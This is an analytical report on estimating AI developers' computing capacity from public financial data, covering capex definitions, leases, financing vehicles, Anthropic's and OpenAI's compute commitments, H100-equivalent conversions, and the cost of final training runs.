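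The table gives figures for 2025, the last complete calendar year.

| Company | What its headline figure counts | Capex in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cash purchases, including warehouses and delivery equipment | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Purchases when the goods arrive, plus the full value of new finance leases | About $118 billion |
| Alphabet | Cash purchases | About $91 billion |
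| Meta | Cash purchases, plus principal repaid on finance leases | About $72 billion |
| Oracle | Cash purchases, mostly of equipment because it leases its buildings | About $35 billion (12 months to November) |

These add up to nearly $450 billion, but the total mixes three definitions of capex and two years. In the financial year to June 2025, for example, Microsoft's capex was about $88 billion including finance leases, but about $65 billion in cash alone. Comparing the larger figure with Alphabet's cash figure would overstate the gap between the two companies.

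Companies also break down their spending differently. Microsoft separates short-lived assets, mainly processors, from long-lived ones such as buildings. Alphabet said that about 60 per cent of its 2025 capex went on servers, and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. Amazon and Meta do not regularly publish a split. Oracle's executives have said that nearly all of its capex buys equipment, so a billion dollars of Oracle's capex probably buys more chips than the same amount of Amazon's.

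### What one quarter at Microsoft shows

*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion between July and September 2026. According to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, that was 30 per cent more than a year earlier, and the share spent on short-lived assets had risen from half to about 75 per cent over the same year.

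Those percentages imply that spending on short-lived assets almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Neither change is visible in the 30 per cent rise in the total. The increase in short-lived assets is the most relevant figure for monitoring compute, but it overstates the growth in AI chips. The category includes ordinary processors as well as the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI, and 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, mentions that it also reflects higher prices for memory and storage, so some of the extra spending bought no extra compute.

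The total was also well below Microsoft's own forecast of more than $50 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Microsoft told investors some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. A shortfall in one quarter can reflect late deliveries rather than a decision to slow down, and the spending may appear in the next quarter.

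Forecasts are announced money, even when a finance director gives them on an earnings call. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Companies revise these forecasts during the year. Microsoft had told investors to expect $175 billion, and in October it lowered this to about $170 billion for what 陆 calls 2026. This almost certainly means the calendar year. If it meant Microsoft's financial year, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027, the company would have to cut its spending to about $37 billion a quarter after December. Anyone adding up several companies' forecasts needs to check that they cover the same months.

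No company in the table reports how much of its capex is for AI. Amazon's figure includes spending on its delivery business. In October 2026 Microsoft reorganised its accounts into two divisions, and the larger one, "Agents and Infrastructure", includes its cloud service Azure, its office software and its server licences. Microsoft also began reporting Azure's revenue in dollars, which is an improvement, but that revenue comes from storing files and running websites as well as from training and running AI models. Any published figure for "AI capex" therefore depends on someone's estimate of AI's share.

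### When equipment starts working

Even accurate capex figures may not show when equipment arrived. Microsoft reported that its cash spending on property and equipment had grown faster than its capex including finance leases, partly because it pays for goods some time after receiving them. A cash figure can therefore jump in the quarter after the chips arrived.

The chips may also arrive long before they can be used. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company was no longer short of chips but was short of buildings with power to plug them into. Chips sitting in a warehouse count toward capex even though they can't train anything yet. A company can also spend little in a quarter and still add a lot of compute by connecting chips it bought earlier.

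Two lesser-known figures in company accounts, depreciation and the value of assets still being built, track installed equipment more closely than capex does, though neither separates AI chips from other equipment. Companies start to depreciate an asset, which means spreading its cost over its useful life, once it is ready for use. If a company's capex doubles and its depreciation hardly moves, much of the new equipment is probably not working yet. Some companies also publish the value of what they are still building. Alphabet, for example, lists "assets not yet in service" separately in its annual report.

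### Rented capacity

Specialist developers rent most of the computing power they use, so it doesn't appear in their own capex. When Anthropic buys computing time from Google, Anthropic records the cost as an operating expense and Google records the data centre as capex. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $9.9 billion in the third (Sean). Ranking companies by capex would therefore place Anthropic far too low, but adding its compute bill to Google's capex would count some of the same chips twice.

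The jump between those two quarters came largely from renting at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic's spending therefore grew faster than its compute, and an outsider who assumed a constant price would overestimate the new capacity. The accounts also give little warning of short-term rentals, since the contracts start soon and end within months.

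Long leases present the opposite problem. A company does not record a lease on its balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building or equipment. Before that, the lease usually appears only in a sentence in the notes to the accounts. These sums have become very large. Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of November 2025, almost all for data centres and cloud capacity. That was seven times its capex for the previous 12 months. Sean puts Amazon's unstarted leases at $165 billion in autumn 2026. These notes are some of the most useful parts of a filing for monitoring AI development, because they describe capacity that does not exist yet.

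A company can rent chips without paying cash at the time. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom, which helps to design Google's TPUs, and may pay with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU that it can use only for its quarterly fees. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, quotes the condition that no amount drawn on a note will "be paid in cash". Broadcom normally charges 9 per cent interest a year and adds it to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent would become about $1.3 billion of debt after three years if Anthropic repaid nothing. Anthropic would have the chips throughout, so anyone tracking only its cash payments would miss them. Counting the whole debt later as spending on chips would overstate that spending, because the debt includes interest.

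### Data centres and chips that someone else owns

Companies also finance AI infrastructure through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for a single project. The vehicle borrows money, buys or builds the asset, and rents it to the company that wants to use it. This keeps the loan separate from that company's own debts and often off its balance sheet.

In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture for Hyperion, a very large data centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 per cent of the venture and Meta kept 20 per cent. The partners expected the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion, and raised most of the money by selling bonds to investors such as the asset manager PIMCO. Meta contributed the land and the construction it had already started, and received about $3 billion in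 return.

If Meta had built Hyperion alone, the $27 billion would have counted as its capital spending over several years. With the joint venture, the debt and most of that spending belong to another company. Meta will rent the buildings as they are finished. The first lease term is only four years, with options to extend, so Meta is committed to paying much less in rent than the campus costs. The bond investors accepted this because Meta also gave them a guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, it will cover part of the loss, up to an agreed limit.

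Hyperion is public knowledge, but someone who relied on Meta's accounts would see only parts of it. Capex would include the servers Meta buys for the campus but little of the building around them. The lease liability would reflect a few years' rent for buildings that might last for decades, and the guarantee would appear in a note. A monitor would have to put these together, and would need other sources to know that they all concerned one site.

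The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's TPUs uses the same method to finance chips. A vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and must then cover most of what is still owed on $30 billion of the loan. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part. In June, before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described it as a loan of roughly $36 billion that was reportedly meant to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

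Epoch AI concludes from this that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a company whose revenue was small when the planning began, and Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. If they succeed, vehicles will own a growing share of frontier AI chips, and the capex of the companies that use the chips will become a worse guide to capacity. Private vehicles do not have to publish their accounts. The same chips can also appear as the vehicle's debt, the supplier's revenue and the developer's future rent, so adding those figures together would count the same capacity three times.

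### How large are Anthropic's commitments?

Contracts for future compute have produced some of the largest and most confusing numbers in AI. Within two months, journalists reported totals for Anthropic ranging from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each total includes, though Anthropic also signed new contracts in that time.

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives the lowest total. It draws on the September draft of the prospectus and counts $518 billion across six partners. Anthropic had promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $252.5 billion between them, and owed $161.2 billion on leases connected with Broadcom. Anthropic described these commitments, which make up 80 per cent of the total, as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. It might never pay the rest, which comes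 to over $100 billion. That includes up to $84.5 billion for xAI, which Anthropic could mostly cancel at 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for capacity that it expected to get from the chip maker AMD.

Forlini published a new total of $542 billion to $567 billion on 26 October, the day the public prospectus came out. The total combines $417 billion of contracts with various providers and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left the TPU estimate out of its own table of commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how the suppliers deploy it and what it costs by then. Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion deal on 31 December 2025. That date can't apply to all of Anthropic's large contracts, since it signed its main agreements with Google and Amazon in March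 and April 2026.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion or more for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The cloud figure includes "at least $389.9 billion" pledged to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. But that sum combines minimum payments of $269.4 billion to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft with a maximum of $120.5 billion to SpaceX, which owns xAI. The total is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum, and Anthropic could end up paying the four suppliers much less.

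On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion in signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment raised this to $900.9 billion. That is $383 billion more than the September total. Larger contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX can account for at most $60 billion of the difference. Most of the rest must come from agreements that the September list left out or that Anthropic signed later. Anthropic had begun leasing its own data centres and chips around the end of September, under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct.

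The table sets out the contracts whose terms are best known.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, or by cancelling capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
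| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion (September draft) | Not stated in the Reuters report | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | By giving 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for later TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | If less capacity arrives or prices fall |

The three cloud contracts are unusually strict. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with certain exceptions. Together with the Broadcom leases, the contracts come to about $437 billion, a little under half of the $900.9 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a stock-market newsletter's count of signed contracts, gives a similar figure of $441.7 billion for what Anthropic cannot cancel, and $218 billion for what it can cancel in part.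 But the newsletter's total for Anthropic is only $671.5 billion. Some of the $230 billion it leaves out may be just as binding, since tenants can rarely cancel a long lease on a new data centre, so about half is best treated as a lower limit on the firm share.

The commitments are also spread over many years. About 8 per cent of the $900.9 billion ($70.7 billion) falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to bring the total incurred to $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies roughly $117 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the 15 years to 2045, or about $30 billion a year. The cloud contracts in the table all end by 2036, so the last of this money is probably rent for buildings and is weak evidence of how many chips Anthropic will have in the 2040s.

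The $70.7 billion is the most useful of these numbers for a monitor. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs ran at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter. If nearly all of the $70.7 billion is for the same kind of cost, Anthropic has already arranged to spend about 80 per cent more over the following year. It could spend more if it rents at short notice again, or less if its suppliers deliver late. This forecast is rough, but few outsiders have a better one, and it can be checked against figures that Anthropic will have to publish.

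A contract can entitle a supplier to minimum payments, but it can't guarantee that the customer will have the money, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic tells investors that it must increase its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. The next year looks manageable, since Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Its ability to meet its commitments for 2028 and later depends much more on customers, most of whom can leave at any time.

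Zinner also shows how hard it is to check a press report against a filing. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the October prospectus showed a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven. The earlier report may have been wrong, included the later TPU capacity, or used a maximum where the prospectus used a minimum. Zinner sensibly does not call the filing a correction, because nothing in it establishes that the two figures cover the same agreements.

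OpenAI's contracts are harder to break down in this way than Anthropic's. OpenAI is the largest buyer in AIStockWire's count, with $730.4 billion of contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of that sum has no published cancellation terms, because OpenAI has no public filing. OpenAI may be as firmly committed as Anthropic, or it may be able to cancel a large part of the total. Until it publishes a prospectus, its commitments deserve less weight than Anthropic's in any estimate of future compute, even though their stated total is larger.

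Firm commitments would also affect how companies responded to an AI agreement. If governments capped developers' total compute, Anthropic might still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion for capacity it could no longer use, unless the exceptions in its contracts covered a change in the law. It would have a strong reason to oppose the cap, and a reason to cheat once the cap was in force. A cap on training alone would be less of a burden, since Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers. Governments negotiating an agreement could read these contracts beforehand and decide who should bear the cost of breaking them.

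## From money to computing capacity

Governments that wanted to cap compute would set the limit in chips or computing operations, but companies report their spending in dollars. Converting dollars into either requires a chip price, and few companies publish what they pay. Analysts have to estimate the price, so their results have wide ranges.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, publishes detailed estimates of this kind. It counts different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch divides the chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Actual speed also depends on other factors, such as memory,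 so two fleets with the same H100e total may do different amounts of work.

### Counting chips from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute", which is mostly chips and servers, from networking equipment. Epoch AI starts from the compute figure, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025. It subtracts 1 to 5 per cent for software and cloud services, uses executives' remarks on earnings calls to split the rest by type of chip, and divides each part by that chip's estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

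In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips, was about $11 billion. Epoch estimates the price of a GB200, the main early Blackwell product, at $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing revenue by price gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each has the computing capacity of about 2.5 H100s, so Nvidia sold roughly 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of Blackwell chips that quarter.

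The prices come from press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional comments by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. They are uncertain because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for this. Most of its 90 per cent intervals, which should contain the true number nine times out of ten, extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

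Huang disclosed Nvidia's total shipments up to October 2025, excluding China, which allows a check on the method. He reported 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These are good estimates for a calculation based on revenue, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices. The errors are also large in absolute terms. The Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips too low, which amounts to nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as Epoch thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

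Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google designs them mainly for its own data centres. Epoch works from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and Epoch attributes around $12 billion of that to TPUs. It then estimates the price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and the margin is 60 per cent, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500. Google's share of the revenue, the production cost, the margin and the mix of chip versions are all estimates.

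Chip counts estimated from indirect evidence can be far off. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of the data centres that use them and on guesses about Anthropic's share of the total. A month later, Amazon said in its quarterly results that it had 1.4 million. Epoch, whose estimate was 1.8 times as high, switched to Amazon's figure.

Chip sales also exceed working capacity because chips take time to install. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were working if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

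### From Anthropic's spending to its chips

Sales figures give a total for the world but do not show who uses the chips. For a developer that rents its compute, analysts can start from what it spends:

Capacity in H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024 from its spending. It divides a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by the annual cost of one H100 equivalent (H100e), which is $1.95 an hour × 8,760 hours, and gets about 209,000 H100e.

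Anthropic was still private, so its spending figures come from the news site The Information rather than from filings. The site reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was rising so fast that neither total reflects the rate at the end of December 2024. The 2024 total would give 146,000 H100e, and the 2025 total would give 398,000. Epoch instead estimates the rate at the turn of the year by fitting a growth curve to both totals. Steady growth would put it at about $4 billion a year, but Epoch uses a lower rate because it thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025.

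The price used to convert spending into computing capacity is also a judgement. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

Epoch estimates the margin of error by giving each input a range, recalculating the answer many times with random values from those ranges, and looking at the spread of the results. Its 90 per cent interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, so the true figure could be about 30 per cent lower or 40 per cent higher than the central estimate.

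### The same calculation for late 2026

Anthropic now publishes its compute costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. The third-quarter total was $9.9 billion, an annual rate of $39.6 billion. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited, as Rijo notes, but they are still a much better source than press reports.

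Choosing a price has become harder because about half of that bill was for short-term compute, which costs much more and so needs a separate price.

A price of $1.50 per H100e-hour is a reasonable assumption for the longer contracts. Epoch cites survey prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals of Nvidia chips in August 2025. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, but Anthropic signed some of its contracts before the rise and uses many cheaper chips.

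The best public guide to the price of short-term compute is a deal in which Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips. Epoch presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to around 280,000 H100s, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, signed in May, costs $1.25 billion a month. It covers a similar amount of compute at the Colossus 1 data centre plus an unstated part of Colossus 2, so Anthropic pays at most about $6.10 per H100-equivalent per hour.

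| Part of Anthropic's bill | Spending per year | Assumed price per H100e-hour | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer contracts | $19.6 billion | $1.50 ($1.20 to $2.00) | 1.5 million H100e (1.1 to 1.9 million) |
| Short-term compute | $20.0 billion | $4.50 ($3.00 to $6.00) | 0.5 million H100e (0.4 to 0.8 million) |
| Total | $39.6 billion | | 2.0 million H100e (1.5 to 2.6 million) |

The ranges reflect only variation in prices, so they are not 90 per cent intervals. The calculation also assumes that the whole bill is for chip time, although some of it is probably for storage and other services. The result is an average for July to September, and Anthropic's spending was growing quickly, so it probably had more capacity than this by the end of September.

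Evidence about particular data centres supports a total of about 2 million H100e. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 added about 280,000, and Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana grew by around 200,000 in the first half of 2026. These add up to 1.67 million, excluding anything else Anthropic rented. But in May, Epoch cited outside forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which would be 4.3 to 5.2 million H100e if its chips were as efficient as in 2025. Either a lot of equipment was due in the last few months of the year, or the forecasts were too high, or Anthropic pays much less for its compute than assumed in the table.

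Anthropic's capacity could soon grow much faster than its spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity in its own dedicated data centres. At the prices in the table, moving $20 billion a year from short-term to long-term compute would add about a million H100e, increasing capacity by half, but the compute bill would stay the same and so would not reveal the increase.

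### Two estimates of OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI has not published accounts, but it has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses: 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. Epoch estimates computing capacity from these figures by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then dividing the power by what each chip and its share of the server need. The mix matters a lot because a megawatt can run about 690 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the chips are H100s, but about 1,210 if they are GB200s. For the end of 2025, this method gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

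Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Using the same kind of calculation as for Anthropic, it got 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million).

The estimates from power and spending differ by only 6 per cent and rest on different facts, so a large error in either is less likely. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, however, because OpenAI did not say whether its figures cover only computing equipment or whole buildings with their cooling. Epoch gives a 90 per cent probability that they cover only computing equipment, partly because the alternative would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The methods also agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from power is 384,000 H100e and the estimate from spending is 506,000.

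### The memo on Anthropic's power

The same two methods give conflicting estimates for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. But in a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9.

Timing is one possible explanation, because the spending covers the whole year and the memo describes the end of it. Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test this. The company spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the reported full-year total of $6.8 billion is right and counts the same costs, it spent $4.5 billion in the second half, so its spending rose late in the year. But OpenAI's spending was rising too, and if it grew steadily at the pace implied by its yearly totals, it had reached about $6.1 billion a quarter by the end of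 December. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, still only 55 per cent of OpenAI's estimated rate at the end of 2025. Timing therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap.

Anthropic may also have paid less for each unit of power. A discount of about a quarter would close the rest of the gap, which is plausible because Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's H100 sells for more than $20,000 and is only about 1.5 times as fast on paper. Amazon will have kept some of that saving, but it could afford to charge Anthropic much less than a cloud company that had to buy from Nvidia.

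Anthropic's chips also did less computing per megawatt. Epoch calculates about 750 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2, compared with nearly 980 for the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. It estimates that Anthropic had 68 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity, a slightly lower percentage than for power.

Differences in accounting could widen or narrow the gap between the spending ratio and the power ratio. Anthropic pays for the computing behind the Claude models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to their own customers, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind Microsoft's sales of its models. Epoch thinks this was roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute. Excluding it would lower Anthropic's spending to about 38 per cent of OpenAI's and widen the gap. However, the memo's figures may cover the power of whole buildings for Anthropic but only computing equipment for OpenAI. If Anthropic's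 equipment used 1.0 gigawatt, the bottom of Epoch's range, the power ratio would fall to 53 per cent and roughly match the spending ratio at the end of the year.

The memo could be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a competitor to its own investors, but OpenAI had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. The data centres also support a high figure. Epoch estimates that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips by the end of 2025. If Anthropic had paid the same price per H100e as OpenAI, its 42 per cent of the spending would have bought about 690,000 in total, leaving little or no room for the Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rented in large numbers. Cheaper chips are therefore probably the main explanation, with growth late in the year accounting for much of the rest. Someone with only the two companies'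 accounts would have ranked their capacity correctly but badly underestimated Anthropic's.

### Splitting up Google and Meta

Google and Meta owned most of the chips they used at the end of 2025, but used them for much more than frontier AI, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
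|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements and satellite images of two sites |

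SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it did nearly all its computing at two large sites that it did not yet share with anyone. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest ranges, although their parent companies publish full accounts.

Epoch estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100 chips in operation. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but did not say whether she was measuring dollars, power or computing speed. Part of that half runs DeepMind's models, which Google Cloud sells to businesses, and other customers, including Anthropic, rent much of the rest. Epoch guesses that DeepMind and its models account for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent overall. It admits to "significant guesswork" and thinks the true share could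 be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in costs for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, which it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. These figures suggest that the two research efforts were of similar size, but Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

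Meta runs large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements people see. It said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes these systems, and not to generative AI. Readers can infer little from this about how Meta divides its chips. If 70 per cent of the spending was on AI and the other 30 per cent counted as core business, another 21 per cent for the recommendation systems would give core business a majority. Generative AI could then have received the remaining 49 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the AI spending. Epoch assumes that about half of Meta's working chips went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range from 33 to about 80 per cent.

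### How much goes into final training runs

Even a perfect estimate of a developer's total compute would not show how much went into any one model. The total includes both serving customers and doing research, and most research compute goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that nobody outside the company uses.

Some companies publish how their compute spending divides between research and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the company's prospectus that most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. Epoch AI's figures for 2025, taken from the prospectuses of two smaller Chinese developers, put research at 79 per cent of compute spending at MiniMax and 95 per cent at Z.ai.

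None of these companies reports what its final training runs cost. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this cost for three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
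| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the research total comes from the prospectus. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs separately, from what is known about each released model:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's maximum operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose training a model took 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Each chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision most of these models used. At 25 per cent utilisation, training takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most training and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million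 to $5.6 million.

The comparison matches each company's spending with the models it released over a period starting and ending three months later, because developers pay for research before a model comes out. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's share may be too high because its research total includes only computing services it bought from others, not its own hardware.

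All three shares measure spending, not operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, whereas developers keep them busy during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. An agreement that capped the operations in a training run would need to use the larger share.

Three companies are too few to establish a general rule. But if Anthropic resembles them and spent $5 billion to $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, its final training runs could have cost anywhere from about $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion. Its accounts would not show where in that range the cost fell.

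### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model, which put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many commentators mistook this figure for the full cost of matching the leading American laboratories. The misunderstanding added to investors' fears that developers would need far fewer chips than expected, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

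DeepSeek calculated the figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 H800s, so the run took about two months. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so it did not actually pay this amount. It said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excludes the later training of R1.

The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's final run would imply roughly $25 million to $58 million of research compute, if final runs took the same share of research compute there as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent far more on buying servers, about $1.6 billion, though the fund used some of them for trading. DeepSeek published no accounts, so outsiders could not compare the $5.6 million with its total spending,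 although they could later make that comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai.

The figure was plausible for what it measured and showed that DeepSeek trained efficiently. A company behind the frontier can also save on research by learning from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu expected such companies to put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly fit it.

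### The falling cost of a given capability

The amount of money or compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Epoch estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Training methods have improved faster. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the halving time could have been as short as five months or as long as 14.

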